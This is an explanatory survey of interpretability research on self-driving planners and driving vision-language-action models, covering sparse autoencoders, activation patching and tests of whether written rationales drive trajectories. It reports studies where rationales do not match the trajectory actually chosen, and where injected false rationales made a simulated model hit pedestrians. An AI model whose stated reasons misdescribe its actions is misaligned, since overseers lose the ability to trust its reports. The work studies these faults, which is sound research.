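A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a list of feature values *z*, most of which are zero. A matrix *D*, called the dictionary, then turns the list back into an approximation of the activation:

*x* ≈ *Dz*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in *z* is the feature's strength. In the example, the columns are the three directions above, and the red light gives *z* = (0, 1, 0). Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimize the average squared error over *N* recorded activations:

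*L* = (1/*N*) Σ_p ‖*x*_p − *Dz*_p‖²

A small error alone does not make the features readable. The list (1, 2, 1) reproduces the red light's activation just as well, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but a reader would think that all three things were present. The top-k rule prevents this by keeping only the *k* highest feature values and setting the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, (0, 1, 0) is the only list that still reproduces the activation. Sparse autoencoders need no concept labels, which is their main practical advantage over a concept layer.

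### Naming features in GTRS and iPad

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard applied the method to two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad, using recordings from NAVSIM. Both planners score a set of candidate trajectories and follow the highest-scoring one. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each criterion, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. iPad focuses on the overall score.

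The researchers inserted the autoencoder just before the scoring module, where the model has one vector for each candidate. They chose this point because the vector has to contain everything the scorer will use. The scorer receives the reconstruction *Dz* instead of the original vector *x*.

The sparse autoencoder chosen for GTRS has 256 features, of which 64 are active at a time. The recommended layer has about 256 numbers, so the autoencoder's dictionary is apparently no larger than the layer it describes. It can still find directions that are more readable than individual neurons, but if the layer holds more than 256 features, some must share a dictionary entry or be left out. A complete explanation of one decision would also be very long, because it would have to cover 64 active features.

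To name a feature, the researchers collected the scenes that activated it most strongly and looked for what they had in common. They also grouped features with similar activation patterns to label related ones together. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to straight roads, and a third to following other road users. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and color.

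The names given to features describe when they are active, which may differ from how the planner uses them. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight on. More generally, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a coherent set of top images does not establish that a feature affects the model's output, and establishing that requires an intervention.

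### Patching a feature to its average

Motzkus and Bernhard measured a feature's effect by activation patching, which is a counterfactual test inside the model. They replaced the feature's value *z*_i with its average over the dataset, left the other features alone, and computed the scores again. The effect of feature *i* on head *h* is the average size of the change:

*I*_h,i = mean | *f*_h(*z*) − *f*_h(*z* with *z*_i set to its average) |

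Suppose a car-ahead feature averages 0.4 and reaches 2.0 in one scene, where the traffic-light score is 0.90. If setting the feature to its average lowers the score to 0.75, its effect in that scene is 0.15. The formula leaves out the sign, so it does not show whether the feature usually raises or lowers the score.

Testing every feature this way would take a lot of computation, so attribution patching first selects candidates using a quicker estimate. It multiplies the head's gradient with respect to the feature by the feature's distance from its average. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) warns that this estimate can be too high or too low, and also follows it with exact patching. Exact patching corrects overestimates, but it is not run on features that attribution patching wrongly discarded. These can include features whose effect has levelled off, which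 gradient heatmaps can also miss.

The strongest links between features and heads form what researchers call a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes circuits as a way to show how components interact across layers to produce behavior, which a list of features cannot do. The GTRS circuit covers only the last step, from features to scores, and does not show how the camera image produced the features. The circuit includes a link if the link's effect exceeds a set fraction of the strongest effect on the same head, so a line in the diagram can represent a small effect if all the effects on that head are small.

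### A car ahead and the traffic-light score

The car-ahead features influenced every scoring head in GTRS, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model has learned a correlation, since a car close in front often coincides with a junction or traffic light. As a check, they repeated the analysis on trajectories likely to hit the car ahead. The same features then influenced the collision heads much more strongly, as expected.

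The patching is good evidence that these features affect the traffic-light score, but the claim that cars affect it depends on the features being named correctly. If the scenes that activate a feature most are mostly queues at junctions, the feature may partly represent the junction or the light itself. Erasing the car from the image while leaving the light in place would help distinguish these possibilities. There is also no evidence that the link makes the driving worse, because GTRS with the autoencoder inserted already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance.

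The finding about iPad's rear camera needs less interpretation. Removing that camera's image did not change the feature activations, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the prediction to the camera. They suggest that other models trained on NAVSIM may not use their rear cameras either, which is plausible but untested. After a rear-end collision, an investigator could not assume that a planner had used the rear video just because the car recorded it. Comparing iPad's trajectories with and without the camera would have revealed the same fault without an autoencoder.

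### The autoencoder changes the model under study

Because the scorer receives a reconstruction, GTRS with an autoencoder inserted is no longer quite the same planner. Motzkus and Bernhard measured the difference with NAVSIM's extended driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and broken rules:

| Features | Active at once | Variance reconstructed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
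| No autoencoder (unmodified GTRS) | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The autoencoder with 128 features reconstructed the activations better than the one with 64, but GTRS drove considerably worse with its reconstructions. The scorer must be sensitive to details that contribute little to the total variance. With one of the largest autoencoders, GTRS drove better than the unmodified model, although nobody had removed any features.

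The researchers still preferred 256 features to 1,024. The larger autoencoders spread information about the car's own speed and acceleration over more features, and the researchers saw a greater risk that features would memorize particular recordings.

### Removing three features

Another experiment in the paper tested whether switching features off could repair GTRS. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 correlated closely with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene and evaluated the trajectories the planner then chose.

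| NAVSIM score | With autoencoder | With three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The overall score rose by 0.096, but part of that gain only offset the drop the autoencoder had caused. The new score was 0.069 higher than the unmodified model's 0.524. The progress score fell, and the researchers describe the new behavior as more conservative.

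This intervention is evidence that the three features affect which trajectory GTRS chooses. It doesn't show that they represented a mistaken concept, because the paper does not explain what the features stand for. The paper also reports no control in which the researchers removed three other features, so the score might have risen only because removing arbitrary features makes the planner more cautious.

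A cleaner test would subtract the three features' contributions from the original activation instead of replacing it with a reconstruction. This would preserve everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and if no features were removed, the planner would behave exactly as it did originally. An investigator would need this version because the planner in the crashed car ran without an autoencoder.

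### How well the names fit

Motzkus and Bernhard say that naming every feature is generally not feasible. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the scale of the problem with a 384-feature autoencoder trained on a planner that uses one front camera. Of those features, 125 fired in fewer than 0.5 percent of scenes. Another 161 fell into four groups that matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns.

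From these groups alone, the researchers could tell whether the route went left, right or straight on in 98.3 percent of scenes. This result is weaker than it seems because the planner receives the route as an input, in the same vector that the autoencoder later decomposes. In a separate test, they combined 9,000 images with different routes and speed histories. The route and the car's own motion accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the features, independently of the image. The exact share depends on the combinations they chose, but a feature in this planner could easily seem to respond to the scene when it mostly reflects the car's speed.

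Gagvani and colleagues then tested whether features that respond to a reason for stopping also make the car brake. They edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. They then strengthened each of these features directly and measured the planned braking. The two effects had the same direction in 61 percent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit explained only about 3 percent of the variation in braking. Some features were much more reliable. For example, strengthening feature 137 increased braking in all the scenes tested. But readers could infer little about a feature's effect on the car from a name like "red-light feature" if the name was chosen only because the feature responds to red lights.

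In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked feature names against labeled images for three models that predict both how a scene will develop and what the car should do. For each kind of object, they picked the feature that best marked its position and scored it on new drives with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary sparse autoencoders averaged about 0.25 over cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. The researchers' own method, which groups related directions into blocks and links neighboring parts of the image, averaged 0.31 to 0.35. In the version trained on less data, roads scored 0.65 and the other three categories averaged only 0.20. One type of autoencoder reconstructed activations less accurately than the standard type but matched the labels better overall, so better reconstruction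 did not guarantee better names.

The researchers also changed features in two simulated scenes where the planner would have caused a collision, and this prevented both collisions. However, they had searched for changes that worked in those scenes, and the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations. Changes this large may show that altering a feature can slow the car, but they provide little evidence about the feature's role in normal driving.

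A feature can also seem to fit its name only because its top examples come from the same drive. NAVSIM contains several scenes from each drive, so ten top scenes with a car ahead may all show the same car on the same street. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore penalized autoencoders whose features let a simple classifier recognize which recording a scene came from. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot models, sorts features into general and memorized ones, partly by how many episodes they appear in. An auditor could similarly check how many drives a feature appears in before relying on its name.

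### Control vectors and probes in models that work from object tracks

Researchers can also start with a property they care about and look for its direction in the activations. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, did this with models that forecast the movements of road users from their past motion and a map. They collected activations for slow and fast road users, took the differences, and extracted the main direction these had in common. The result is a control vector *V*, which they added to the activations during a forecast with an adjustable strength τ:

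*h*′ = *h* + τ*V*

Raising τ increased the forecast speed almost in proportion. The relationship became slightly more linear when the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, computing the differences between sparse features and translating the result back. The share of variation that a straight line explained rose from 96.9 to 98.4 percent. With this method, a τ of −50 roughly halved the forecast speed. On a test set where the researchers had halved the road users' future speeds, this setting cut the average error of the best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17 metres.

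The intervention clearly supports the claim that the direction controls forecast speed, but calling it a speed vector does not establish that it represents only speed. Taş and Wagner built another vector for the difference between pedestrians and vehicles. With the autoencoder, it pointed only 7.8 degrees away from the speed vector, so adding "more like a vehicle" is nearly the same operation as adding "faster". The angle was 10.9 degrees without the autoencoder, so the sparse features made these two concepts harder to tell apart.

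In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of object-level planners to predict where nearby vehicles would be in one to four seconds. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen quantity from a model's activations. Before collisions in simulation, the signal for the area next to the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. If the finding holds for a real planner, an investigator could tell whether the planner never represented the other vehicle or represented it too late, even when the object list is correct in both cases.

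To test whether the planners used this information, Jeon and colleagues changed the internal forecast for one vehicle and checked whether the car's own plan changed. It did in 113 of 181 cases across three models. However, they read the plan with another probe instead of letting the car drive on, so the result shows that one internal signal affects another, but not how the change affects driving.

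### Inside driving VLAs

*What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) examined Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 by erasing objects, one at a time, from front-camera images in 210 scenes. Erasing a bus moved the average predicted path by 0.66 metres, and erasing a car moved it by 0.35 metres. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket.

The results for individual objects were unstable. When the researchers repeated the test with three random seeds, only about 6 percent of objects kept the same rank within their scene. They conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object, but random variation in the trajectories could explain the instability at least as well. The test conditions were also unusual, because the model received one still image with all other cameras blanked out.

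Panda and colleagues then compared the activations before and after each removal. In about 17 percent of cases, the last token before the trajectory network hardly changed, but the accuracy of the predicted path changed more than in the median case. They describe this as influence that bypasses the token. This can happen because, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, the trajectory network reads stored information from every token in every layer of the language model. Monitoring only the last token would therefore miss most of the information that passes from the language model to the trajectory network.

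The logit lens, a standard tool for language models, did not help. It translates a layer's activations into the words that the model would produce if that layer were the last. Erasing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, and the word "bus" sometimes became more likely after the bus was erased. Panda and colleagues infer that the model does not represent objects as words at any layer. It may still represent them in another form, which a probe or a sparse autoencoder could find. The paper mentions sparse autoencoders among its tools but reports no results from them.

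The choice of layer matters when training a sparse autoencoder on Alpamayo. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* estimated how much each part of Alpamayo 1.5's language model matters to the written rationale and to the trajectory. The two rankings largely agreed up to layer 21 of 36 and then diverged. In the late layers, the parts that mattered to the rationale drew mainly on other text, while those that mattered to the trajectory also drew on the images and the car's recent motion. A feature from a late layer could therefore be important to the rationale and have almost no effect on the trajectory, so patching experiments should measure the effect on both.

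## Whether a model's written reasons determine how it drives

A driving VLA gives its reason in a sentence, which is far easier to read than a list of 64 active features. The text also has no fixed fields, so a rationale could mention a police officer's raised palm, which ChauffeurNet's pictures could not show. But in the late layers of Alpamayo 1.5, the parts that matter most to the rationale are not the ones that matter most to the trajectory. The rationale may therefore be a plausible account of a decision the model reached some other way. Researchers can test this by changing the text and checking whether the trajectory changes.

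### From captions to rationales

BDD-X, published in 2018 by Jinkyu Kim, John Canny and three colleagues, was the first large collection of reasons for driving decisions. Annotators who had not driven the cars watched about 7,000 driving videos and described what each car did and why, for example that it slowed down because the light ahead was red. The researchers then trained a network to write such captions for a driving model, and made it attend to the same parts of the image as that model. This narrows down the possible reasons, but one patch of an image can contain both a pedestrian and a traffic light, so the caption could still cite the wrong one.

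Wayve's LINGO-1 (2023) learned partly from drivers who explained their actions aloud as they drove, but it produced only commentary. LINGO-2 (2024) is a single model that produces both commentary and a trajectory. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 followed in 2025, Alpamayo 1.5 in March 2026 and Alpamayo 2 Super in August. R1 and 1.5 generate one sentence before each trajectory, for example that the car should nudge left because a trash bin sticks out into the lane.

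*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 130 methods that give a driving model some intermediate form of reasoning. Text is still the most common form. According to the survey, the main risk with descriptive text is that it merely rationalizes an action chosen by a separate planner or action module.

### How text can reach the trajectory

A model's architecture determines whether its written rationale can affect its trajectory at all. Let *c* be the rationale, *a* the trajectory, and *x* everything else the model receives, such as images, recent motion and instructions.

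In AutoVLA, one decoder writes the rationale and then a series of action tokens, each of which stands for a short movement from a fixed list. Every token depends on all the earlier ones, including those of the rationale. In Alpamayo, a separate action module computes the trajectory from the language model's stored values for the text and images. ORION, a VLA trained in the CARLA simulator, also has a separate planner, which receives only one vector summarizing the language model's state. All three models draw the trajectory from *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*).

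OmniDrive generates a written rationale and a trajectory in parallel. Its planning head doesn't receive the rationale, so the trajectory comes from *p*(*a* | *x*), and editing the rationale can't change it.

Under *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*), the trajectory can depend on the rationale but doesn't have to, because *x* already contains everything the model based the rationale on. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter ideal in which each step of the rationale depends only on the step before, and the trajectory only on the last step. The text would then work like a concept layer and have the same problem of limited capacity, since "nudge left" doesn't specify how far or how fast.

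### What text scores measure

Researchers usually grade a model's written rationale by comparing it with a reference text, and its trajectory by measuring its distance from the human driver's. Neither grade compares the rationale with the trajectory. If an engineer replaced the planner with one that always turns left but kept the same rationales, the rationales' scores would not change.

The BDD-X captions used as reference text are onlookers' guesses about why a human driver acted, so they can't be evidence of why a model did. Suppose a caption says the driver stopped for a red light, but the model stops because of the brake lights of queued cars. The model's rationale would score higher if it cited the red light than if it correctly cited the brake lights.

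Similarity in wording is also a poor guide to similarity in driving. Tang and colleagues note that "trash bin" and "stalled car" are very different terms, although a driver avoids both objects in the same way. "Nudge left" and "nudge right" differ by one word but lead to opposite movements.

### Editing the rationales of four models

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Gabriel Manalu and colleagues let four driving VLAs write their rationales, then edited the text and recomputed the trajectories with all other inputs unchanged. They used three random seeds for each of 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of annotated drives, and 349 recorded events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

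Two of the edits remove the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with the same number of meaningless tokens. The other three change the decision. In one, a language model rewrites the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. In another, a template negates it, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear. The last inserts a decision from another scene.

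Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each rationale and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ = *D*(*a*_edited, *a*_original) − *D*(*a*_paraphrased, *a*_original)

Here *D* is the ADE between two trajectories from the same model. The distance the path moved when the camera images were blanked serves as a reference for judging whether Δ is large. All values in the table are in metres.

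| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Meaningless tokens | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
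| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to whether a normal text is present than to its content, while Alpamayo 1.5 responds more to the content. Rewriting its decision moved the path by 19 percent of the blanking effect, and the other two changes of decision moved it by 14 and 18 percent. Deleting the rationale moved the path barely further than paraphrasing it did. This suggests that Alpamayo 1.5 can usually plan from its other inputs, but that a false rationale can still distort its path. An investigator who only tested deleting the text would miss this influence.

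Blanking the cameras is a doubtful yardstick for interpreting the 19 percent as weak coupling, as Manalu and colleagues do. If a model fully followed a change from nudging half a metre left to nudging half a metre right, the endpoint would move by one metre and the ADE would be less than that, perhaps 15 percent of the blanking effect. If it fully followed a change from driving on at 10 metres per second to braking to a halt, the endpoint would move by more than 40 metres. So 0.639 metres could mean that the model followed the edited text completely or hardly at all, depending on the mix of decisions. A better yardstick would be the distance the path *should* have moved under the edited text. ADE also has no direction, so it can't show whether the path moved the way the new text described.

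The researchers then left the text alone and erased from the video the object that the rationale had named. In the scenes they inspected, the new rationales no longer mentioned the object, so the text does depend on the images. However, the trajectory did not always change with the rationale. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's rationale changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed nearly the same.

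### Nudges on curved roads

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited rationales matched the driving. For scenes where a model's rationale described an upcoming move to the left or right, they looked at which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Stated and actual side agreed | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
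| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

By this measure, both Alpamayo models do no better than chance. But which side the endpoint falls on can be misleading if the road bends. On a curve of radius *R*, a car that stays in its lane for a distance *d* ends up about *d*²/(2*R*) to one side of its original heading. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is 64 metres at 10 metres per second. Even on a gentle curve with a radius of one kilometre, a car staying in its lane would end up about two metres to the side, more than a typical nudge.

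*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a real example from Alpamayo 1.5, in which the model's rationale was to nudge left around a trash bin. The lane curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. Measured from the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the rationale. A car that nudges around an obstacle and returns to its lane within 6.4 seconds could also end up on either side.

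Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for curvature, so their figures don't establish that Alpamayo 1.5 contradicts itself in half of all scenes. AutoVLA's seven-metre separation suggests that its statements mostly concern turns at junctions, in which case curvature would matter much less for it. If so, curvature could account for much of the gap between the models. Measuring the same 155 trajectories from their lane centres would show how much.

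AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, and "turn left" in that instruction can produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn, so the high agreement between its text and its driving isn't proof of faithfulness either. This would explain why the two match so well even though changing the stated decision has little effect on the driving.

### False rationales in a simulator

Uber researchers found the same difference between agreement and influence in other models. In *VLADriveBench*, they compared what ORION and the two Alpamayo models wrote about speeding up or slowing down with what the cars did in CARLA, and then replaced the text. ORION's text and driving agreed in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13 percent on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the car slowed down early and the text still called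 for braking when the car was already crawling.

Replacing the text reversed the ranking. ORION was responding to the text, but not to its meaning. A rationale that normally made ORION brake shortened its planned path by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the model's path over the next two seconds by 0.33 to 0.39 metres, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened the path. These changes added up when the model drove continuously. After 5.9 seconds of false text about a car ahead, it had travelled 20 metres less than normal.

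The researchers then placed obstacles on the simulated road and supplied text saying the road was clear. When the model used its own rationales, it stopped every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The false text made no difference when a stopped car blocked the lane.

Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real video, so CARLA's artificial images probably made it rely more on text than it would on a real road. The researchers therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits. ORION was trained on CARLA images, so this mismatch doesn't affect its result, which agrees with the weak effects that Manalu and colleagues found on real video.

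The crashes also show that faithfulness carries a risk, because an error in a rationale that helps determine the driving can cause a crash. Mistakes in ORION's text are less likely to affect its driving, but the text also explains little about why it drives as it does.

### Questions about causes

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand what causes a car to act. It sorts the visible objects in 850 recorded scenes into three groups. An *active* object, such as a green light, is one whose absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's motion. A *dormant* object would become active after one realistic change within half a second, for instance if a pedestrian stepped off the curb. A *distractor*, such as a parked car out of the way, is neither active nor dormant.

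The researchers used these labels to generate 7,285 questions, including what would happen if the light turned red, and 1,000 reference trajectories for such changed scenes. They tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from Nvidia, scored highest at 70.6 percent, and the best driving VLA scored 69.3 percent. Four driving VLAs scored below the 45.8 percent expected from random guessing, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9 percent.

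A model may score below chance for reasons other than a poor understanding of causes. The researchers marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it, and they attribute ORION's score of zero on all the multiple-choice questions to this. A model trained to write one sentence about its next movement may also do badly on quiz questions about causes that it handles correctly on the road.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and trajectory error was −0.1, so models that answered better did not plan noticeably better. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A comparison across models also can't show whether a particular model uses its rationale. AutoVLA, for example, might follow or ignore its text regardless of how well it answers the questions.

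Chembu and colleagues examined that question separately in a scene where the car accelerates through a green light. They gave four models five false rationales: caution because of a pedestrian, an emergency stop at a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5 planned nearly the same path each time, even when the researchers hid the camera images, the car's past motion, or both. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, began to follow the text only when they hid the images.

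### Why the results for Alpamayo 1.5 differ

| | Manalu and colleagues | *VLADriveBench* | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 recorded events | Two empty simulated roads, plus obstacles | One recorded scene |
| New text | Edited versions of the model's own rationales | Sentences written in the model's style | Five descriptions of other situations |
| Measure | ADE beyond that of a paraphrase | Forward distance, crashes | Visual comparison of plotted paths |
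| Influence of text | 0.48 to 0.64 m | 0.33 to 0.39 m shorter for braking, crashes in some trials | None |

The number of scenes could explain much of the disagreement. An average over 349 events can include many in which the text has no effect. The green-light scene may be one of these, especially if the view was clear. Small changes are also easy to miss on a plot, where a shift of 0.4 metres over two seconds is hardly visible beside a 20-metre path.

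These explanations don't account for the trials without images or past motion. A model that reads its rationale should plan different paths for an emergency stop and a left turn when it has no other information. The false text may never have reached the part of Alpamayo that computes the trajectory. That part reads stored values, which the language model has to recompute after any change to the text. *VLADriveBench* recomputed them and confirmed that inserting the model's own rationale in the same way left the trajectory exactly unchanged. This shows that the insertion procedure doesn't itself alter the trajectory, but the result would be the same if the inserted text never reached that part of the model. To rule that out, researchers need to insert text that is known to change the path, such as the braking sentences from *VLADriveBench*.

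Unfamiliar images are a less likely explanation. Alpamayo's training data included neither images from the cameras used for Chembu and colleagues' scene nor images from CARLA, yet the text had a strong effect in CARLA.

Alpamayo 1.5's rationale likely affects its path, at least when the text conflicts with the scene. Two tests with many runs found an effect, and one test of a single scene found none. It is still unknown how much the normal rationale affects the path on a real road.

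### Planning from the car's own motion

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Xurui Song and colleagues hypothesize that current training teaches models to plan the car's path from text inputs about its speed, past positions and route, and that the rationale is a byproduct. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

DriveMind, a dataset built to test this, contains about 50,000 driving samples with rationales written by the language model GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 received the correct scene data and the path that the human driver went on to take, and had to explain that path. Each rationale was therefore written to fit an action that was already known. A model trained to imitate these rationales learns to produce a path and a matching reason, but the training doesn't require it to derive one from the other.

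The researchers trained versions of the same model with different inputs and scored them over three seconds:

| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale, images, motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images, motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Rationale and images only | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

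Song and colleagues found that a model trained without a rationale, and even without images, drove as well as one trained with both. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether one finished model uses its text. But Song and colleagues also tested a single finished model. When they replaced the decision in its rationale with a contradictory one from another scene, its scores fell by only about 0.2 points.

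They then added a false sideways speed to the motion data, equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. The planned endpoint moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. In every sample they inspected, mirroring the car's past path from left to right made the plan change sides as well, while the rationale still described the correct maneuver.

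The experiments are convincing for these models, but three seconds is a short test. The results, like DrivoR's good NAVSIM score without current images, may not carry over to whole routes. A longer test might show that images help, and perhaps that rationales do too. The strict form of the hypothesis also can't hold for every driving VLA, since false text made Alpamayo 1.5 crash.

### Facts that can rule out a trajectory

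One remedy is to write a rule that uses the text, rather than rely on a network to use it. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) left a finished planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged. A separate language model looked at the scene and filled in a fact sheet with the state of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the free distance and the positions of other road users.

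They first gave the facts to two trained components that help choose the path, and detected no benefit. Then they added a fixed rule that compares each of the planner's 32 candidate paths with the sheet. The rule discards a path if, for example, it crosses the stop line at a red light or passes within half a metre of a listed road user. The car follows the remaining path that the planner ranks highest, or the planner's original choice if none remain.

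Every intervention therefore has a cause that an investigator can look up. If the car braked because the sheet gave a free distance of 12 metres, the investigator can check that number against the video and, if it is wrong, rerun the rule with the correct distance. This explanation is narrower than a rationale because it covers only the moments when the rule intervened. The rest of the driving comes from Drive-JEPA, which remains a black box.

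On navhard, a difficult version of NAVSIM, the rule raised the driving score by 2.4 points. It scored 3.5 points higher with the right facts than with facts from another scene. Jain and colleagues also tested changing the path in the same frames without consulting the facts. The rule scored 2.0 points higher than this, a difference that could be due to chance. With perfectly accurate facts, the difference was 3.6 points and statistically significant.

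Much of the problem is thus the quality of the facts. The language model missed about a third of the red lights in real images. Adding only the limit on free distance to a stronger version of the planner raised the score by 0.3 points on navhard and lowered it by 2.0 on the ordinary test. Like an object list, the sheet also leaves out anything it has no field for.

### Training for consistency

Nvidia used reinforcement learning to make Alpamayo 1.5's rationales and trajectories consistent, but did not do this for the public version of R1. Negating the stated decision moved the path by 0.60 metres in 1.5 and 0.10 metres in R1, and the effects measured in *VLADriveBench* were three to five times as strong in 1.5 as in R1. The training probably contributed to these differences, but how much is uncertain. *VLADriveBench* reports that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data,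 whereas Manalu and colleagues treat the reinforcement learning as the only difference between the models.

In July 2026, Foutter and colleagues proposed a more detailed reward. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a maneuver before it plans a path. A second network, Pinocchio, checks five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to maneuver, justification to path, and maneuver to path. The reward combines these checks with the accuracy of the path.

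On about 20,000 German driving scenes, training with the new reward made all five links consistent in 61.4 percent of cases, compared with 57.5 percent when rewarding similarity to reference rationales and 43.4 percent when training on trajectory accuracy alone. The new reward increased trajectory error by about 4 percent compared with training on accuracy alone.

Google's Gemini model judged consistency in these tests, and Pinocchio had learned from Gemini's judgments, so part of the gain may reflect what Gemini tends to rate highly. Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on 87 to 95 percent of examples, though, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can write a consistent rationale and compute its path in some other way. Editing the trained model's rationales, as Manalu and colleagues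 did with their own model's, would test whether the path had come to depend on them.

The researchers hoped consistent reasoning would help in rare situations, so they used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded correctly in both its text and its path in 7.6 percent of the scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is five scenes versus three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. All the models failed in more than 90 percent of the scenes.

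### Comparing text and trajectory during a drive

A car could also compare each rationale with its trajectory before acting on either. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of rationales and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove in scenes that Nvidia had reconstructed from real recordings. They first had people judge only the rationales. The reviewers found 50 unreliable, including 43 that made a claim the scene didn't support, such as saying a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. They judged 40 of the 52 rationales about following another car to be reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

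Of the 100 reliable rationales, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't match what the rationale said. The judges could see the road, so this is a much better estimate than the left-right comparison of how often Alpamayo 1.5 departs from its text. It still isn't a rate for normal traffic, since the researchers chose the scenes for variety and one person labeled most of them.

They then automated the comparison. A rule that matched phrases to movements had an F1 score of 0.38. Language models that received the text and the path's raw coordinates scored 0.56 to 0.62, and often mistook a bend in the road for a lane change. When they also received the car's distance from the lane center, they scored 0.65 to 0.82. The best one, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms.

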